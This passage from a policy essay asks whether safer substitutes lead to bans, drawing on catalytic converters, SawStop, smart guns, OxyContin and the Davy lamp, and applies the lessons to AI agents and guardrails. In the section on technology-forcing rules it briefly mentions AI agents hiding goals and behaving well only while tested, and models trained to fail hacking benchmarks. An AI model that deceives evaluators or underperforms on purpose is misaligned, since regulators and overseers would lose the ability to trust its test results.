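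In the carbon cases, producers had decades to build political influence, and voters rarely thought about refrigerants or solar tax credits. AI is already so unpopular that support from an AI company can hurt a candidate. Restricting dangerous AI without a safer substitute is therefore more plausible than the strategy assumes. But many opponents of data centres are probably worried about electricity bills, land or jobs, and may have no view on whether an AI system should be an agent.

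### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Critics say large companies support safety rules to keep out smaller ones. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that damaged start-ups.

The economic argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose a safety law costs every company $5 million a year in staff and paperwork. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million. The small company might give up, and the large one would gain its customers.

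Anthropic replied that California's law exempts small companies. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The same $5 million would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. A start-up building products on someone else's model would pay nothing directly.

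The charge also implies that incumbents would support such laws together, but they are divided. OpenAI's president and one of the largest investors in AI fund the main campaign against state regulation. The narrower charge that these laws suit Anthropic in particular is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic already does most of what they require. That doesn't make the laws bad, since a good rule always requires the least change from companies that already behave well. The charge would be stronger against a future law that required a specific safer design that only one company could build. Diamond faced this objection over matches and answered it by giving up its patent.

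### Rules that did not wait for a substitute

Governments have already passed several AI safety laws and proposed more, although no safer product exists yet, so regulation does not have to wait for one.

In September 2026, large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

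| Measure | Legally binding | What it asks for | Restricts a kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | No |
| Manchester Compact | No, still a proposal | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Unclear |
| EU AI Act: largest general-purpose models | Yes | Testing, reduction of serious risks, security, incident reports | No |
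| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | Yes | No social scoring, and no emotion recognition at work or school, with some exceptions | Yes, but defined by use |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | A published safety framework that the company must follow, and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's law | No |

The binding rules for frontier models all require companies to build them carefully. A company that does its tests, publishes its policies and reports its accidents may still sell an agent as capable as it likes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. California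 also had a chance to forbid the release of dangerous models, but both states ended up with disclosure rules.

Rules about care therefore do not have to wait for a substitute, but the restriction the strategy wants may have to. The lack of a substitute is only one possible reason why nobody has passed such a restriction. Legislators may also doubt the danger, fear losing ground to China, or find it hard to define an unsafe agent. A safer product would help with the definition, because a law could require what the product had already achieved, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

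The EU's ban on certain AI practices is a partial exception. The EU banned some systems, such as those used for social scoring, without waiting for a safer alternative. This was politically easy because few European voters or companies depended on them. Restricting the most dangerous future agents might be easy for the same reason if it happened before customers had them. It is largely too late to do this for today's agents because customers already have them.

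Burnham's call could lead to a rule of this kind. If "human control" meant that no AI system may improve itself without human direction, the rule would restrict something companies have strong reasons to want but few customers yet rely on. If it meant only that a person must be able to supervise the system, most companies could say they already comply. Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law, so even the stricter rule might not bind anyone for some time.

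Rules about care could also make stricter ones easier to adopt later, much as efficiency standards came before carbon prices. Outside auditors would have a commercial interest in making audits compulsory, and their reports could give legislators better evidence about which systems are dangerous. But the companies being audited choose and pay the auditors, who may therefore prefer standards that their clients can easily meet.

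## Rules that came before the substitute, and substitutes that brought no rule

A government can demand a safer product before anyone sells one. The United States did this with car exhaust in 1970, and manufacturers eventually met the demand. A much safer table saw has been on sale there since 2004 but hasn't led to a rule requiring safer saws. A New Jersey law meant to promote safer handguns probably helped keep them out of the shops.

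### A limit that no car could meet

By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so drivers had little reason to pay for one. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, carmakers did not adopt the invention. The government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and the case ended in a settlement.

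The Clean Air Act of 1970 was a technology-forcing rule that required new cars to emit 90 per cent less pollution within about five years. Senator Howard Baker had insisted on cuts faster than existing technology allowed, according to National Geographic. The table shows the limits listed in EPA's *Milestones*, in grams per mile, and what happened to them.

| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 Act | Interim limit for 1975 cars | When the original limit took effect |
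|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The Act let carmakers request a one-year extension if they could show that the technology was not available. The EPA refused in 1972, but an appeals court made it reconsider, and in 1973 the agency granted the extension and set the interim limits. More delays followed, and in 1977 Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

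The interim limits still cut hydrocarbons by about 63 per cent and carbon monoxide by about 56 per cent from 1970 levels. They were strict enough that carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars from the 1975 model year. New cars now emit roughly 99 per cent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

The law's threat was serious because a company could not legally sell a model that failed the test. But nobody believed that the government would close General Motors and Ford, so carmakers could hope for a delay if they all failed together. That delay was harder to get because companies such as Engelhard and Corning wanted to sell converter parts and had good reason to show that the limits were achievable. Honda also made it harder by building an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which it could do because the law set a result and left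 the method to engineers.

### How converters drove out lead

Lead coats the metals inside a catalytic converter and stops them working, so the EPA required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Almost every new car then needed unleaded petrol, and demand for leaded petrol fell as old cars were scrapped. Some drivers still put leaded petrol in cars with converters to save a few cents, although the new cars had narrower filler necks to prevent it.

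The agency also limited lead because of its effects on health. In 1985 and 1986 it cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, and it banned all leaded petrol for road vehicles after 1995. EPA figures show that lead in the air fell by 94 per cent between 1980 and 1999. The average level in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years, so petrol accounts for only part of the fall. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

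For petrol itself, the substitute came before the ban, as the strategy predicts. Unleaded petrol was on sale everywhere for two decades before the ban on leaded petrol, and by then few drivers still needed the leaded kind. But drivers had switched to unleaded petrol because of a rule about cars.

A safer alternative to lead had been available from the start. In the early 1920s, General Motors was looking for a fuel additive to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel burns too early and damages the engine. Its chemist Thomas Midgley knew that mixing alcohol with petrol would work, as would benzene, though benzene is also toxic. But alcohol had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel, while a few grams of lead were enough for a gallon. General Motors could also patent the use of lead, whereas anyone could distil alcohol.

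Several workers died of lead poisoning in 1924 while making the additive, and the US government held a conference on its safety the next year. The industry said that lead had no adequate substitute. An expert committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and leaded petrol stayed on sale for another seventy years. Alcohol would have been more expensive and might have lost to lead anyway, but no large company had as much to gain from it as General Motors had from lead.

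### The saw that stops at a finger

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw whose blade stops when it touches skin. *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017) explains that the saw puts a small voltage on the blade, and that contact with a hand changes the current. A brake then jams a piece of aluminium into the blade and stops it in less than five milliseconds, so the user gets a nick when an ordinary saw might have cut off the finger.

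This product should be easier to sell than a catalytic converter, because most of the harm falls on the person using the saw. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposed *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that Americans need medical treatment for about 49,000 blade-contact injuries a year, 9 per cent of them amputations. A bench saw, the cheapest kind of table saw, has a 5 or 6 per cent chance of injuring someone during its ten-year life.

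Gass's company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in 2004. By 2023 its cheapest model cost $900, while ordinary bench saws started at about $140. The choice rule suggests that many people should have paid the extra $760. The commission valued the injuries from an average bench saw over its lifetime at $3,503 and assumed that the technology would prevent 90 per cent of that cost. Adler's figures imply that about a quarter of the cost falls on other people, through insurance premiums and taxes. The average buyer would therefore avoid about $2,400 in harm.

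Most buyers chose an ordinary saw anyway. Adler attributes this to people underestimating risks they feel they can control. That is probably true of many woodworkers, but there are other explanations. Pain and suffering, which the commission valued from jury awards, make up 69 per cent of the estimated cost, and a buyer may put a lower price on them. Someone who uses a saw twice a year also faces much less risk than the average owner. Many woodworkers told the commission they wanted the safer saws to be available but did not want to be forced to buy one.

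The safer saw had no visible effect on the national number of blade injuries. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between. Other manufacturers had meanwhile introduced better blade guards, but many users take them off to see the blade or to make certain cuts.

### Why the other manufacturers resisted

Gass had first tried to license the invention to the large manufacturers for about 8 per cent of a saw's wholesale price. His company later alleged that the manufacturers met in October 2001 and agreed that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would. They supposedly feared that if one company sold a saw that spared fingers, injured customers of the others could sue, arguing that an ordinary saw was defective.

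In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the alleged boycott plausible enough for the case to continue but rejected the claim that the manufacturers had conspired to manipulate safety standards. The same court ended the case in *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018) because SawStop had sued too late. No court decided whether the boycott had happened. The fear of liability was reasonable, though, since a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw and the First Circuit (2011) upheld the award.

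Table saws brought in less than 1 per cent of revenue at the five largest manufacturers, an even smaller share than CFCs had at DuPont. The saw makers could easily have afforded a rule, but they had nothing to gain from it. DuPont expected to own a profitable substitute, whereas the saw makers would have paid royalties to a competitor and, by their trade association's estimate, $2 million to $10 million each to redesign their products. The commission expected total sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent.

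### Twenty-two years without a rule

Gass and his colleagues petitioned the commission for a mandatory standard in 2003. It formally began work on one in 2011 and published proposals in 2017 and 2023. In the proposed test, a probe standing in for a finger would move towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut the probe no deeper than 3.5 millimetres, roughly the depth at which a cut starts to need complex treatment. As with the car exhaust rules, manufacturers could use any method that passed.

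The commission estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It appears to have calculated these totals as if the technology prevented every injury. With the commission's own figure of 90 per cent effectiveness, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. But the rule would also have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws.

Patents became the strongest argument against the rule. SawStop had more than 100 patents and had used two of them to get a trade commission to ban imports of a competing Bosch saw, which pulled the blade down without destroying it. In February 2024, SawStop (2024) promised to give one important patent to the public on the day a rule took effect. Three months later, it sued another competitor, Felder, over three other patents. The *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) concluded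 that the company meant to act as a gatekeeper.

Adler had answered this objection in 2017. SawStop had promised to license the technology to anyone for a royalty of at most 8 per cent, which would add $37 to $57 to the cost of a typical bench saw. If it kept that promise, the royalties would be small compared with the injuries. But the lawsuits made the promise hard to trust, and *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) reports that several companies said SawStop had turned them down. Diamond gave up its match patent before Congress voted, whereas SawStop offered only one patent, and only after it had got its rule.

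In August 2025, under new leadership, the commission announced it was dropping the proposal. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* objected to regulations that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition. The withdrawal became official on 29 September, and any further attempt would have to start with a new proposal (Federal Register (2025)).

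### New Jersey's smart gun law

A smart gun, or personalised handgun, fires only for an authorised user. It could prevent some shootings by children and thieves, though not by the owner. New Jersey spent $1 million developing the technology and in 2002 passed a law to make it compulsory.

New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* would count smart guns as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to one dealer, in New Jersey or any other state. Two years after the attorney general confirmed this, the state police would have six months to draw up a list of approved models. Six months after that, dealers could sell no other new handguns, apart from antiques and guns for the police, the armed forces and certain shooting competitions.

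A single sale in California could therefore lead to a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey three years later. In 2014 two dealers, one in California and one in Maryland, were preparing to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked only near a special wristwatch. Both backed out after protests from gun owners, and the Maryland dealer received death threats. Later that year, according to the NRA (2023), which opposed the law, New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 did not qualify under it because anyone could fire the pistol if the watch was close enough.

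By 2019 even supporters of smart guns blamed the law for holding back sales across the country, FOX 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available* reports. One supporter quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *Four new NJ gun laws including revamped push for smart guns* said the law had led to threats to boycott manufacturers. The state replaced the law that year. A commission now sets standards and approves models, and each dealer will have to offer at least one approved smart gun alongside ordinary ones.

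The law was probably not the only obstacle. Gun owners had boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, two years before the law passed, after the company made an agreement with the federal government that included work on smart guns. The iP1 also cost about $1,800 with its watch and fired small-calibre ammunition, so it might have sold badly even without the law. In 2014 the law's sponsor offered to seek its repeal if the NRA promised not to obstruct smart guns, but the NRA did not agree.

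### Why a promised ban invites resistance

The New Jersey law gave people who wanted ordinary handguns a reason to oppose a product they could otherwise have ignored. If a million gun owners would each pay $50 to avoid the ban, the first sale of a smart gun would cost them $50 million in total, while the dealer might make $5,000 from selling the new model. A boycott that cost the dealer slightly more than that would be enough to stop the sale.

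A higher threshold would make the ban harder to block. If it took effect only after smart guns had won a third of the market, opponents would have to discourage a very large number of buyers, and no single dealer would be to blame. A fixed date removes the incentive to block the substitute, since doing so does not postpone the ban. Under the Clean Air Act, a carmaker that obstructed catalytic converters might have ended up with no cars it could legally sell. The Act weakened this effect by allowing for an extra year, which rewarded companies for showing that the technology did not work.

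| Case | Who would pay | Who held the patents | Was the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | All car buyers, through higher prices | Several competing companies | Yes, with a deadline in law, though companies could expect delays |
| Table saws | Saw buyers, and manufacturers through redesign and royalties | Mostly SawStop | No, the regulator worked on a rule for years and then dropped it |
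| Smart guns | Gun buyers in one state, who would lose their choice | Small specialist companies | Enough to alarm opponents, but not to make large manufacturers invest |

The rule on car exhaust could work even though drivers had little reason to want converters. The saw is more discouraging for the strategy, because the technology already worked and its buyers would have benefited most.

### What a technology-forcing rule for AI would need

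Supporters of safer AI have openly said that they want regulation to follow its success. Companies that depend on today's agents could buy a safer rival and close it down, or deny it computing power. There is little sign of this so far, and Nvidia has donated computing power to LawZero. But no law yet requires a ban if Scientist AI succeeds, so the companies have less reason to obstruct it than New Jersey's gun owners had to obstruct the iP1.

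AI companies could also come to fear liability, as the saw makers did. If one company adopted a guardrail that clearly prevented accidents, people harmed by other companies' agents could argue in court that those agents should have had it. This risk might lead other companies to adopt the guardrail quickly, or it might make every company reluctant to go first.

Some of the conditions that helped with car exhaust could hold for AI. A law could apply to every company from the same date, so that no laboratory would lose customers by complying alone. Interim limits would give the government an option between banning the leading models and giving up. Independent developers could show that a target is achievable, as the converter suppliers did. If LawZero published its design freely, a dispute like the one over SawStop's patents would be less likely. The hardest condition to meet is the political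 willingness of legislators to keep some very powerful companies' newest models off the market.

Targets for some dangerous abilities are fairly easy to write. A law could require future models to succeed at fewer than 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks like Moonshot's, and leave the method to developers. Companies might train their models to fail that particular test, so the regulator would have to keep the tasks secret and change them often.

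Hidden goals are much harder to measure. A saw responds to a rubber probe as it would to a finger, but an AI agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Volkswagen deceived regulators in a much simpler way, with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only while the tests lasted.

Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system causes no disaster in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a disaster per trial is below about 3/*n*. To show that this chance is below one in a million, a company would need about three million realistic trials without a disaster. A law could instead demand a mathematical guarantee. That might work for a power grid, but not yet for Scientist AI, because nobody can check its guarantee.

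Hyperdimensional's *Science, Standards, Laws* objects to laws that punish developers for bad outcomes before there are reasonable technical standards for a properly functioning model. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest that regulators begin with broad principles, such as that frontier AI should be "safe and secure", and make them more specific as knowledge improves. This is sensible while nobody knows what to measure, but a broad principle cannot force companies to develop new technology as the Clean Air Act did. An engineer told to make an agent "safe and secure" has no target comparable to the 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile that Honda's engineers knew they had to reach.

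## When a safer product moves the harm or adds a new one

A safer product can take over its market and still leave people no safer overall. It may cause a new kind of harm, or its users may switch to something more dangerous. A safety device can also make a dangerous activity attractive enough that people do much more of it.

### Substitutes with a harm of their own

Safer refrigerants have introduced new harms twice, first with CFCs and then with the HFCs that replaced many of them. HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, DuPont's most important CFC substitute, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

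HFC-134a was still an improvement, because the main CFC it replaced warms the planet seven or eight times as much. The problem was the growing demand for refrigerators and air conditioners. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. The amendment took effect in 2019 and now has 175 parties. Most industrial countries must cut their use by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries have until the 2040s to make similar cuts. Governments had known that HFCs were greenhouse gases since at least 1997, when they listed them in the Kyoto Protocol. When they did act, adding HFCs to a treaty that already worked was probably much easier than starting again.

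Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, can imitate the hormone oestrogen. Makers of "BPA-free" goods often replaced it with bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which have very similar molecules. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies and found that both substitutes had hormonal effects about as strong as those of BPA. Most of the studies used cells in a laboratory, so the harm to people is uncertain. A rule against one named chemical encourages companies to switch to the most similar one. The European Union's 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging therefore also covers other bisphenols that the EU classes as hazardous.

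A safer AI system could have a similar flaw. A system with no goals might still give an accurate answer to someone planning an attack, and the safety theorem for Scientist AI does not cover misuse.

### The painkiller that was harder to crush

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that the American company Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill contained a large dose of oxycodone and released it over twelve hours. People who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* links the company's interest in such a pill to growing pressure from regulators.

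The safer version of OxyContin replaced the dangerous one almost completely within months, at the same price and with the same pain relief. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that misuse of the drug fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. But deaths involving heroin, which had been fairly steady for a decade, more than tripled over the same four years.

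Many other drug policies changed around 2010, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. If the new pill was responsible, heroin deaths should have risen most where people had misused OxyContin most. The share of people who misused it ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Before 2010, this share had almost no relation to a state's heroin deaths. By 2013, a state one standard deviation higher in misuse had about 0.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, an increase of 47 per cent on the earlier average. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new pill could explain as much as 80 per cent of the national increase in heroin deaths up to 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

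The 80 per cent figure is less certain than the comparison behind it, which shows how much more heroin deaths rose in some states than in others. Getting a national total from that comparison requires assuming that a state with no OxyContin misuse would have seen no effect.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied on timing instead. They found that, between 2009 and 2011, the trend in heroin deaths changed most sharply in September 2010, the month after OxyContin was reformulated. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in the same quarter, while none of seven other opioids showed a significant downward break. They concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. Their test only failed to rule this out, so a modest net rise or fall in deaths is also possible. In states with high oxycodone use but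 little heroin, combined deaths did grow more slowly.

Their figures also show why even a small amount of switching to heroin matters. Each year, an estimated 0.15 per cent of recreational painkiller users die of an overdose, compared with 0.5 per cent of heroin users. Deaths would fall only if fewer than 30 per cent of those who gave up the old pill moved to heroin, assuming the rest stopped using opioids. If heroin became twice as deadly, the limit would be 15 per cent.

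Heroin became deadlier after 2013, when dealers increasingly mixed it with fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison between states to 2017. By then, a state where earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people because of the reformulation. Alpert had told the American Economic Association that the new pill might bring later benefits if fewer people began abusing opioids. Powell and Pacula found no sign of this in admissions to drug treatment.

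### How far to trust the link with heroin

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) makes the main criticism, using newly released records of every pain pill sold in the United States between 2006 and 2014. OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of oxycodone pills, or about 20 per cent by strength, and the generic pills were still easy to crush. In areas with high OxyContin misuse, extra sales of generic oxycodone offset 68 per cent of the extra fall in OxyContin sales. Like the earlier studies, Zhang and Guth found that earlier OxyContin misuse predicted a rise in heroin deaths, but it no longer did once they accounted for generic oxycodone.

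This objection is serious but not conclusive. The same areas tended to use both drugs, so their effects are hard to separate. In Zhang and Guth's main analysis, generic oxycodone did not significantly predict heroin deaths either.

Others question the timing. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites research in which people were already moving to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but reply that this does not explain the sudden change in 2010. Evans and colleagues considered whether Florida's crackdown on clinics that sold opioids freely had caused the rise. Most of the crackdown took effect a year too late to have started it, and they calculate that it explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states that had depended on those clinics.

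*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that some users moved to heroin less directly, through Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid. Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after the OxyContin switch. Its maker then made that pill harder to crush too, and more users moved to heroin. People could still dissolve and inject the new Opana ER, and public health researchers have linked it to a 2015 HIV outbreak in Indiana.

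The new OxyContin probably did push many people towards heroin, though how many is still in dispute. The critics and the original researchers agree that total deaths did not fall, which matters more for the strategy. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* does report declines in some narrower harms, with fewer calls to poison centres and fewer overdose deaths involving OxyContin-type pills. The new pill would have looked like a success to anyone who counted only those harms.

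AI customers could respond the same way if the leading laboratories replaced their agents with safer systems while capable open-weight agents remained available. Some would accept the safer systems, and others would move to software that no company monitors.

### The miners' safety lamp

Coal miners once worked by candlelight, and the open flames could ignite methane in the air. In 1812 an explosion at Felling Colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. History Today's *Davy’s lamp described* dates the first effective safety lamp, made by the chemist Humphry Davy, to November 1815. A fine metal gauze around the lamp's flame kept it from igniting gas outside. Adams explains in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp* that the flame also changed colour and shape when methane was present, so the lamp could warn miners of danger.

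In 1835 a parliamentary committee reported that 447 people had died in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the safety lamp, and 538 in the 18 years after. It attributed the increase to the mines producing much more coal, partly from gassy seams that nobody had dared to work before. Sourcing Innovation's *Two Hundred Years Ago Today …* repeats the popular version, in which the lamp increased accidents by making miners feel safe in places that had been closed.

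The evidence for that version is weak. Deaths rose by 20 per cent, so if coal output rose by more than that, mining a tonne of coal became safer. Records from before 1815 are poor, so some of the apparent increase may come from better counting. The figures also don't show how many miners would have died if owners had opened the same seams using candles for light.

Some of the deaths came from faults in the lamp rather than from riskier mining. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* describes lamps whose gauze became red hot and set off the gas. As late as the 1880s, a royal commission warned that the older Davy and Stephenson lamps, still common in British mines, were unsafe (Science Museum Group collection, *Safety lamp*).

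Better equipment eventually reduced deaths from explosions even as mining grew. Methane explosions killed 42 French coal miners in 1885. By about 1900 the number had fallen by three-quarters, although the workforce had grown by two-thirds, so the risk to each miner was about 85 per cent lower. Murray and Silvestre (2014), in *Small‐scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, stress improvements in lamps and ventilation and find no role for electrification in this period.

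### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. The best-known study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineers had estimated that American road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the seat belts and other devices the government had made compulsory. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that about as many had died with them. His figures over time also suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths, which would be expected if protected drivers took more risks. However, his comparison between states did not show this pattern, and the main result depends on a forecast that may have been wrong.

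Later research often finds a smaller effect or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. But Munich taxi drivers given anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as those without them.

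James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) helps explain the difference. People are more likely to compensate when they notice the safety measure, have something to gain by changing their behaviour and are free to change it. Better brakes let a taxi driver finish a journey sooner, whereas a seat belt helps only in a crash and so gives the driver less reason to speed.

### A guardrail can sell more agents

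AI guardrails are complements to agents, and Hedlund's conditions suggest they are likely to lead to risk compensation. A business that buys a guardrail knows it is there and can save money by running more agents or by removing the employees who check the agents' work. If those employees caught half of all dangerous actions and the guardrail also catches half, replacing the employees with the guardrail makes the agents no safer.

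Total risk is the number of uses multiplied by the risk of each use. It falls only if:

growth factor in use < factor by which the guardrail divides the risk per use

Suppose companies run 1,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The expected number of accidents is one a year. If a guardrail halves the risk of each agent and companies respond by running 3,000 of them, the expected number rises to 1.5. To prevent an increase, the guardrail would have to cut the risk per agent by at least two-thirds. If use grew tenfold, it would have to cut the risk by at least 90 per cent.

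Supporters of guardrails can reply that companies are deploying agents anyway, which is a strong reply because only the growth that the guardrail causes should count against it. In this example, the guardrail prevents accidents overall if companies would have run more than 1,500 agents without it. If they would have run 2,500, there would have been 2.5 accidents, so the guardrail prevents one, even though accidents are more common than before. If they would have run only 1,200, it causes 0.3 extra accidents.

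The reply is therefore most convincing for jobs such as programming, where agents are already common. It is weaker for jobs such as running a power station, where the danger may be keeping agents out. These jobs would be like the gassy seams, and a few of them could outweigh a large improvement elsewhere. If the guardrail halved the risk from the original 1,000 agents but also led companies to put 200 more agents into jobs with a remaining risk of 1 in 250 each, expected accidents would rise from 1 to 1.3, even though use had grown by only a fifth.

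A guardrail may also prevent everyday accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Customers will mostly judge it by accidents such as deleted files or mistaken payments. If it prevents nearly all of these, they will have good reason to run many more agents. But if it cannot detect an agent that is hiding its goals, the risk of a catastrophe will grow with the number of agents, and people will see little reason to slow down because small accidents are rare.

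## How much risk the remaining users of the dangerous version pose

Some people keep using the dangerous version even when a safer product is very successful. If nine in ten drivers give up leaded petrol, roughly nine-tenths of the lead from cars disappears, and removing the rest is less urgent. But if a single AI agent can cause a catastrophe, the number of people who have switched to safer AI matters much less.

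### The chance of at least one disaster

Suppose *n* people still use the dangerous version, and each has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so:

chance of at least one disaster in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Remaining users | Each has a 0.5% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
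|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 1% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |

Cutting the number of users from 1,000 to 100 removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk in the right-hand column but leaves a 39 per cent chance of disaster in the other column. The expected number of disasters a year, *n* × *p*, falls tenfold in both cases. With the higher risk per user, it falls from 5 to 0.5, which still makes a disaster quite likely. With the lower risk, it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and two disasters in the same year are so rare that the chance of at least one is almost equal to the expected number.

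Going from five disasters a year to one every two years is a great achievement if society can recover from each one. If the first is irreversible, the main benefit is time, since at the higher risk the average wait for it rises from about ten weeks to two years. Small risks also add up over time. A hundred users who each have a 0.01 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster pose a combined risk of only 1 per cent a year, but 39 per cent over fifty years.

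The formula is less reliable if the remaining users all run the same AI model. A hidden flaw could then make many agents fail together, so removing some of them would help less than the table suggests.

### Who refuses the safer product

The table also assumes that all users are equally dangerous. This is optimistic, because the people who most want what a safer product prevents have the strongest reason not to switch to it.

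Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 users are careful and each have a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The other 10 are reckless or malicious and each have a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 46 per cent. If 900 careful users switch to the safer version, it falls only to 41 per cent. If the 900 were instead made up of 90 per cent of each group, it would fall to 6 per cent. Stopping only the 10 dangerous users would reduce it to 9 per cent.

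Some people who keep the dangerous version will just be slow to switch, like the companies that never got round to encrypting their websites. A safer product can still make the dangerous users easier to find, because the police or a regulator would have to watch, say, 100 people instead of 1,000.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the general problem in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the whole island's safety depends on whoever builds the lowest wall. He contrasted this with goods that depend on everyone's total effort or on the single best effort.

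Scott Barrett later applied these distinctions to international problems. Cutting carbon emissions depends on total effort, whereas eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because one infected country could reinfect the rest. Inventing a safer AI is closer to a best-effort good, since one laboratory could do it for everybody. But preventing a catastrophe that any single user could cause depends on the weakest participant, so inventing a safer AI does not guarantee that the catastrophe will be prevented.

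### Replacing bomb-grade uranium

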